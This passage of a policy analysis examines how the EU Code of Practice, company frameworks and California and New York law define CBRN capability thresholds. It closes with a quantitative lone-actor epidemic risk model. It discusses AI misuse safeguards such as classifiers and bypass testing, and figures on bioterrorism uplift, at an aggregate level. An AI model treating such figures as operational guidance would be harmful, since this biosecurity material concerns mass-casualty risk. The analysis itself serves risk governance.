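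To make the tier measurable, METR compares other models with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three 2025 models whose developers adopted extra safeguards because the models might have reached a comparable biological threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, shows otherwise.

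This approach is practical because a company can run the benchmarks in days, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. But the three developers were being cautious and had not established that their models gave that much help, so the measurement shows only that a new model resembles some models that worried their developers. The definition also specifies a severity, 100 deaths, but no probability.

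In its template, METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because it thinks AI models can't overcome the difficulty of getting the material. Both judgements are plausible, but the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk that companies must assess, so a company that copied the template would have to defend the omissions. The argument for leaving out radiological weapons is weaker, because a count of deaths misses contamination and disruption.

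Before releasing a model that reaches the tier, the company must check the identity of users who want advanced chemical or biological help, monitor for misuse, and confirm that thousands of hours of testing have not found a general way around the safeguards. It would not release the model's weights, the numerical values that would let anyone run and alter a copy. The Code itself requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier.

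METR notes that a company whose models have already reached this tier needs a second tier, and suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. Most leading developers are probably in this position by late 2026, so they now need the second tier, which METR only outlined.

### Forecasts, competitors and later guidance

Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code, discussed these forecasts in March 2026. A forecast could give the AI Office time to prepare tests and ask about safeguards. But because each company defines its own tiers, a distant date may mean only that its next tier is very high.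 The AI Office would learn more if it also asked every company to forecast when its models will reach the same specified ability.

The Taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports a presentation on how data about real use can inform risk assessments after release. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company advance its models' capabilities when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. It set strict conditions on evidence and procedure in its meeting report of 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

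Neither subject is specific to CBRN, but marginal-risk clauses matter a good deal for it. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's model, a second source adds little risk, although each company can then cite the other's model to justify its own, as can happen with baselines. The clause also needs an expiry condition, because the argument fails once the rival fixes or withdraws its model.

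The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how a company should divide up the oversight, ownership, monitoring and independent checking of risk. This guidance helps to establish who answers for a decision that a CBRN risk is acceptable, but it does not help with writing the scenarios or tiers behind that decision.

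GovAI's report of the same month deals directly with biological risk and makes nine recommendations. They include having companies report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. The report also recommends evaluating "trusted access" programmes separately, because evaluations have mostly focused on the standard public version of a model. GovAI is a subcontractor in the CBRN consortium, so its recommendations may also reach the AI Office through the consortium. Some of them would need official guidance or a revised Code.

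### Whether the Code covers specialised biological models

All of these requirements apply only to general-purpose models. It is disputed whether the Act treats any model that works only with biological data as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The test case is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins, including for medicine. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests.

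In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If the chance of success at each of four independent steps rose from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would roughly double. But they also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

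The legal argument for coverage starts from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. Under one recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as having significant generality. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Another recital names CBRN risks and lower barriers to weapons development. An annex mentions biological sequences in its criteria for systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing such risk even if it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that the Commission's later guidelines contradict this concern about biology.

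Those guidelines provide the main argument against covering ESM3. They describe a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission uses language as a criterion because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. ESM3 does none of this in human language, and all its tasks concern proteins. The guidelines exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems, and ESM3 looks more like these than like a chatbot. The annex doesn't solve this problem, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk.

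The version of ESM3 that anyone can download may also fall short on computing power. Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training at about 10^24 FLOP, but that is closer to what the largest version would need. The downloadable version is the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units of training data. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each unit of data, its training would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the guidelines' figure.

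The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the case against coverage is stronger on the current text. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, although they think it should. Interpreting "general-purpose" to include a protein model would also fit badly with a chapter meant for the handful of companies developing the most advanced general AI. A separate rule for dangerous biological models would be cleaner, if the evidence of risk justifies one.

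The Code does cover such models indirectly, because its list of risk sources includes a general-purpose model's access to tools, such as other AI models. If a company's chatbot can operate a protein model for someone who couldn't do so alone, the company should therefore include that combination in its CBRN scenarios. But this puts the duty on the chatbot's developer, who can't control who downloads the protein model.

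## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds

A company that has to write risk tiers under the Code can start from the capability thresholds it already publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish theirs in documents that each company wrote for itself and can change when it likes. The exact wording matters because it determines when a company has to add safeguards to a model, and because California and New York now attach legal duties to these documents.

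OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used both versions when it compared the three companies in July 2026. Anthropic revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often, and the version in force since 8 July is the ninth since 2023 and the fifth of 2026.

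### Five thresholds, clause by clause

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic also has two, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind has one, CBRN uplift level 1.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Kind of weapon | Baseline | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical | Tools available in 2021 | No figure in the threshold itself |
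| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody, if the model can do the work through tools and equipment | Novel and highly dangerous; without a human, also regulated biological threats | None given | No figure in the threshold itself |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Known chemical or biological | None given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel chemical or biological | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
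| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same person, someone with basic technical training who could not make a known weapon alone. Google DeepMind instead defines the actor by resources, so a trained biologist with no money would fit its wording better than OpenAI's. A wealthy group with no scientists would count as a novice under OpenAI's definition but might have too many resources for Google DeepMind's threshold.

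Only Google DeepMind's threshold covers all four kinds of weapon. In 2025, OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research but set no threshold for them. Anthropic's 2025 threshold included them, but its current policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Even substantial help with a radiological device would therefore not cross any published threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic.

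The thresholds differ most in their baselines. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, which avoids the moving baseline that Koessler and colleagues warned about. Suppose novices would succeed in 2% of attempts with the tools of 2021, and each of five new models adds two percentage points. The fifth model gives an uplift of two points over its predecessor but ten points over 2021, and with a fixed date the company has to count all ten. But the measured uplift then includes help that anyone could already get from other companies' models, so it becomes a poorer measure of what one more release would add. It also becomes harder to measure, since few volunteers in 2026 still work as people did in 2021.

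Anthropic uses 2023 as the baseline for CB-2 and gives no baseline date for CB-1. Anterola and colleagues interpret Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which has the same form as its CBRN threshold, as a comparison with a world without generative AI. They also note that Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the expected outcome, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if very few people want to carry out the attack.

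None of the five gives a number of deaths. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 implies millions of deaths. The meaning of "catastrophic" in CB-1 is less clear. In a footnote, Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Very few attacks with known weapons would cause harm on that scale. Anthropic nevertheless treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, so in practice it must be counting less severe harm as catastrophic.

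### What a company must do after a crossing

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches its High threshold, the model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body reviews it before release.

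Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For CB-1 it promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. For CB-2 it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts the ASL-3 protections among the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do.

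The recommendation to the industry at CB-2 is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get reliable help from the model or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. That probably requires security meant to withstand most state attackers, around level 4 on the scale of the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone.

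Crossing CB-2 therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. In the policy, Anthropic does promise to delay development in some competitive situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could give highly effective weapons advice without triggering those promises. Anthropic says it remains free to pause anyway, as any company is.

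### Declaring a crossing as a precaution

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold at the time covered models that could significantly help people with basic science backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic was "unable to rule out" the level of uplift that would require the protections.

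Anthropic had decided after its previous launch to put safeguards on its next flagship model regardless of the test results. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind uses a separate "early warning" alert for such cases, which it sets below the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that alert for CBRN in August 2025.

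These decisions make sense if a company compares the mistake of leaving off safeguards that a model needs with the mistake of adding ones it doesn't. In a made-up example, an unprotected model that has crossed the threshold adds $1 billion a year in expected damage, and the safeguards cost $30 million a year. If there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed, the expected damage from releasing it unprotected is $100 million a year, so the safeguards are worth their cost. The company would have to be more than 97% sure that the model was below the threshold to justify leaving them off. Trials that could give that much confidence are slow, and the company can remove a safeguard later if the trials show that the model didn't need it.

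Once the safeguards are on, the company also gains little from finding out whether the model crossed the threshold, because confirming that it did would change nothing and showing that it didn't would require an expensive study. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* describes how Anthropic came to use Opus 4 as a reference point, giving ASL-3 safeguards to any model with similar or greater general capabilities. This is cheap and cautious, but it means Anthropic bases its treatment of later models on a judgement it made without knowing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The threshold's wording also doesn't explain how general capabilities relate to a model's ability to help with weapons.

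### The 2026 system cards

In 2026 Anthropic became more definite about its lower threshold, CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records CB-1 as "likely crossed" because the model could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic became less definite about its upper threshold, CB-2, but did not count it as crossed.

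Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 is available only to a few trusted partners. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges it to be below CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

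Anthropic published a wider Risk Report in August. According to a news summary on Webull, an investment platform, the company rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again held its judgement "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

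*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the September decision, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but warns that this level of testing is likely to be too shallow for stronger models. The reviewers want Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Their agreement is some evidence for the decision, but reviewers who rely mainly on the company's own tests will share any blind spots in those tests.

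The precaution had visible drawbacks in June. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's own apps send a blocked question to an older, less capable model and tell the user which model answered. A student asking about cell division could lose access to the new model for reasons unrelated to the student. But the block let Anthropic offer the model to everyone else while it worked on a more precise filter. This was probably a fair trade for a few months, though a permanent block would deny the best tools to people who develop vaccines.

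Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold also protects nobody if the safeguards aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one of the disclosures in the August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that would stop even the actors described in CB-1. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, but the missing logs weaken that finding. The gap began the same month Anthropic first activated the safeguards, so for eleven months the public record of what it did about its threshold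 was partly wrong.

### How Anthropic reworded its upper threshold

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold above the novice level several times. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026 the threshold covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced that with the present test, which a model meets if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Such a model would let a well-resourced team take a novel weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

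Anthropic said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas notes that the company presented the change as a clarification, but it was more than that. Read literally, the old threshold about assisting expert teams covered a great many models. A team of scientists works faster with any model that can summarise papers, correct code and spot an error in a plan, and many people would call that significant help. If Anthropic had applied the old wording as written, it might have had to declare that the threshold had been crossed by models that nobody thought could produce a new pandemic weapon.

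Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors and judged it to be below CB-2. These statements are consistent under the May wording, because a model can greatly speed up a team's work without substituting for a specialist the team lacks. They would be hard to reconcile under the earlier wording, unless the uplift did not extend to weapons of the required severity.

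The new test is better in one respect, because specialists can use evidence to argue about whether a team still needs a particular kind of expert, while "significantly" can be interpreted to fit any result. An evaluator could give a team the model but not the expert, set harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and see where the work stops.

The test also leaves out state weapons programmes that already employ the specialists. Such a programme has nobody to replace, so a model that doubled its speed would not meet the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, thezvi accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. Anthropic itself considers this a real danger, and writes in its post on Fable 5's safeguards that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate state programmes. The March 2025 threshold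 explicitly covered some of those programmes.

The timing of threshold changes is also a problem. If a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model even if it doesn't technically cross a threshold. He isn't against ever loosening a rule, but thinks it should take a much stronger case when a model is about to cross a threshold, since people in a hurry to release something will find reasons. Anthropic could meet most of this objection with little effort if, whenever it changes a threshold shortly before a launch, it judged the new model under both the old and new wordings and published both results.

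*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* instead proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons for Fable 5 while judging that the model was below CB-2, so something other than the threshold had triggered them. Google DeepMind's early warning alerts already work a little like the proposed levels. Intermediate levels would be useful if each one came with a stated response. Otherwise, a company would have to interpret more thresholds without taking on any further obligations.

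### The case for judgement and the case for measurable triggers

Anthropic's original policy had more numerical requirements than its current one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind the 2023 original as "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability. The first version required evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling could push a model past a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer and extended the interval to six months. It also stopped tying decisions to tests specified in advance and instead required a general case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

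The company had reasons for this. Tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers, or can be much easier to meet than the threshold they represent. The best tests changed so often that having the board approve each set was impractical. The science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer, and the company found that testing every three months led it to put frequency ahead of quality. These are real difficulties, and for CBRN the reasons for keeping tests private are also reasons not to publish exact triggers.

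Anthropic now says it can't specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, but admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. That is sensible if such a body exists, but until one does, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its own safety argument is adequate.

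The old numerical rules made breaches easy to identify, an advantage the new policy has mostly lost. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Neither lapse was dangerous, but the company reported them because it could see that it had broken a rule. That is harder to see with a phrase like "significantly help", which sets no number or deadline.

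In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice found |
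|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The risk analysis row matters most for thresholds. Even a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI wants companies to state that limit as a probability and a severity, then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. For instance, if a model reached a given test score, its filters would have to block a given share of attempts to bypass them.

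SaferAI scored companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. It scored whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, so a company could raise its score by adding precise but badly chosen commitments. The scoring also involved subjective judgement and used a framework that some of SaferAI's own people had helped to write. However, SaferAI gives quotations and reasons for each of 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific ones.

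Anterola and colleagues also argue that if outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company with a weak one can claim to be keeping the same promises as its rivals, which puts pressure on the rivals to relax theirs. They propose a common minimum that any company could exceed, although for biology they found too little evidence to set a number. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, runs an *AI-Bio Workstream* that aims to develop common approaches to biological thresholds. The workstream lists two publications, from December 2024 and March 2025, on how to classify and report evaluations.

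A company could combine a measurable trigger with staff judgement. It could publish the trigger and treat it, as in METR's sample tier, as a presumption that only evidence shown to an outsider could overturn. Staff would still use their judgement when a test misleads, but they would have to explain publicly why they departed from its result. For CBRN, an auditor or the AI Office could hold the exact test and keep it secret.

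### The harm lines in California and New York

Legislators have been more willing than companies to set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the ways a model could do this, including by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes harm from information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a frontier model.

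New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Anterola and colleagues, the Act now uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The statutory figure is far below the companies' own thresholds. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under both states' laws, but it would fall well short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm and of COVID-19's roughly seven million recorded deaths. SB 53 also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have no thresholds. Anthropic deals with the mismatch by using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the policy that contains CB-1 and CB-2, and handling the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.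 A reader has to look in those documents to find how the company manages the risk of a 60-death attack.

The laws define severity precisely but leave probability vague. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a one in a hundred chance per year or one in ten thousand, and a company has to decide which. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, the laws specify only the severity half of a risk threshold. They also don't forbid a model that reaches the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe both laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, but SB 53 works mainly by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, including the thresholds they choose for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk.

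SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise to act when a model gives "significant" help is much harder to break than a promise to act at a score of 70%. The law would work better if regulators could also find a framework inadequate because it is too vague to violate.

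Anthropic, at least, supports a numerical line in law. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that any new rules define catastrophic risk as SB 53 does. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can consistently support a line of 50 deaths for legal duties and a much higher one for its strictest safeguards. But if 50 deaths is the right point to start assessing a risk, Anthropic could state how likely it thinks an attack of that size is with its current models, and how likely it would have to be before CB-1 protections were no longer enough.

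## A risk model for a lone actor causing an epidemic

Estimating how much more likely an attack becomes once an AI model crosses a capability threshold requires a risk model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built one at GovAI for a single scenario, in which a lone actor makes a virus and causes an epidemic. He starts from a test result that a company might plausibly obtain, for example that an AI model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to produce a known virus in a laboratory. He then estimates how that would change the chance of an epidemic. In his central estimate, the chance rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten either way.

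### Why one narrow scenario

Righetti defines a "lone wolf" as one to five people who want to cause harm and take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make several weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on them. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

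He chose epidemics because of their size. Raising the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. To add 1,000 deaths a year without contagion, terrorists would need to carry out more than ten biological attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people. According to a review he cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

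Righetti chose lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could help them more than it could help a group that can already make a weapon. He calls the result a lower bound on the biological risk from AI, since the same AI model might also help groups and states.

### Three barriers and a test for each

The barriers Righetti considers are choosing a virus that would spread, producing it, and handling the rest of the operation (planning, obtaining materials and delivery) without getting caught. The experts he interviewed mostly denied that any one barrier stops everybody, or that removing one would guarantee success. They preferred to compare the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an attacker has to find a way through every slice. Righetti therefore models combinations of barriers.

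He attaches a test to each one. For production, a randomised trial would have to show that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce a known virus in a laboratory within three months. For the operation, judges appointed by the US national security community would have to give graduates' plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. For choosing a virus, a majority of a similar panel would have to judge that an expert team's candidate was likely to be comparable to COVID-19.

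Unlike the companies' thresholds, these definitions put a number on "significant" help. Even if Anthropic says that a model has probably crossed CB-1, its lower threshold, the model might not pass Righetti's production test.

### Turning security evidence into numbers

The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the money and education to try, the share who could produce a virus, the share of those who could also manage the operation, the share who would want to, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. For most of them, Righetti sets out the experts' arguments on each side, collects the relevant numbers, notes which are probably too high or too low, and uses judgement to choose a figure.

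Nobody has data on how often a lone actor who could produce a virus would also manage the operation, so he looks at comparable cases. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to acquire a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological weapons, only 10 of 48 succeeded. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two injured the target. He treats that rate as a lower bound because presidents are so heavily protected. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists, which he treats as an upper bound because they were better resourced. He estimates a rate of around 20% for ordinary novices, then raises it because anyone who can produce a virus is probably more capable than average.

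His report gives the adjusted rate for graduates inconsistently, as 26% in one table, 33% in another and 50% in the text. The summary table also mislabels the people who would succeed as "caught or stopped". The discrepancy in the rate is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Motivation is harder to estimate. Past cases of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon, if they had been able to, suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. The rate of assassination attempts on US presidents would give about 0.1. Righetti uses 0.03 for graduates and ten times that for trained biologists, who are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

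| Righetti's central figures | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could produce a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could produce a virus, with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also manage the operation | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
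| Would try each year, per million, with AI help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Multiplying down the first column gives about 20,000 biologists who could carry out an attack today. The figures for all three groups together imply a little less than one competent attempt per century. Righetti gives such an attempt a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and puts the average toll at 2.5 million deaths, based on natural pandemics.

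He says much less about the 20% than about his other inputs, because explaining it would mean discussing which viruses might spread. The figure draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and he offers more detail to some decision-makers on request, so outside readers have to take this step of the model largely on trust.

The risk model accounts for persistence indirectly. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month last a year. Yet answers to an expert survey imply that most graduates who would succeed today would keep going for at least a year. An AI model that helps only very patient people would therefore change little. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI model has to get people through production in three to six months, before most quit.

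### The results and the reviewers

| | Today | AI helps with production and the operation | AI also helps choose a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Deaths per year, Righetti's median | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% range | 146–35,000 | 1,000–305,000 | 4,000–985,000 |
| Deaths per year, median of six expert reviewers | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

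Help with production and the operation increases the number of capable people elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people who become capable belong to groups that rarely want to try to cause an epidemic.

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year, although multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750. The figures differ because he reports the median of 100,000 simulations, while "expected deaths" normally means the average. The average is much higher than the median in a distribution with a long upper tail. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal (the skewed shape he assumes for many of his inputs), the average is about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with AI help. The average is the right number for weighing the cost of safeguards against the harm they prevent, so his headline increase of 12,000 deaths a year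 is probably too low on his own assumptions.

Valuing each life at $8.75 million, Righetti converts the 12,000 deaths into about $100 billion a year and concludes that an AI model this capable would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition contains no probability, so an epidemic would meet it however unlikely it was, which makes Righetti's probability a useful addition. He thinks the risk justifies targeted safeguards, which he compares to making seatbelts compulsory rather than banning cars.

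Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft, entered their own figures and could override what the model implied. Righetti reports that their medians mostly matched his, which is true of the levels but less so of the increase. The experts' median rises from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000 when AI helps with production and the operation, an increase of 2,000 compared with Righetti's 12,000. Subtracting medians is crude, but the gap is large. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The reviewers also gave their figures after seeing his, which would tend to pull them towards agreement. He acknowledges this and accepts it so that reviewers could have detailed evidence.

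### The assumptions that move the estimate

Righetti attributes most of the width of his ranges to uncertainty about how often trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic and how bad the worst epidemics could be. He also finds that some inputs have a much larger effect when they change together. If only graduates' success rate at production rises, to 10%, the model's estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only their motivation rises, to one person per million, the estimate stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

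The central figures in the first table also imply that most of AI's effect comes from things that no trial measures. If the trial finds what Righetti specifies, and graduates' success at production rises from 1% to 11%, that change alone raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%. (Simple multiplication gives slightly different results from his simulations.) But he also assumes that the same AI model would double the biologists' success, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make non-biologists twice as likely to try, because knowing that AI improves their odds would make the idea more attractive. With those changes added, the chance reaches 1.14%, so the trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. Removing only the assumed change in motivation lowers the chance to 0.69%.

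These assumptions are all plausible, and leaving them out would probably understate the risk. But if a company ran the trial and announced a sevenfold increase, that figure would be based mostly on judgement. The operational test contributes even less to the number. Righetti leaves that row unchanged because he expects the AI model's help to be roughly offset by the lower ability of the extra people who now get through production.

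### Asking for the conditional probability directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that used a shorter method. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to Wish Pittsburgh, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

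Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026. For these conditional forecasts, each participant had to work out mentally what Righetti calculates from six inputs.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% with no assumption about AI. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a living virus. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

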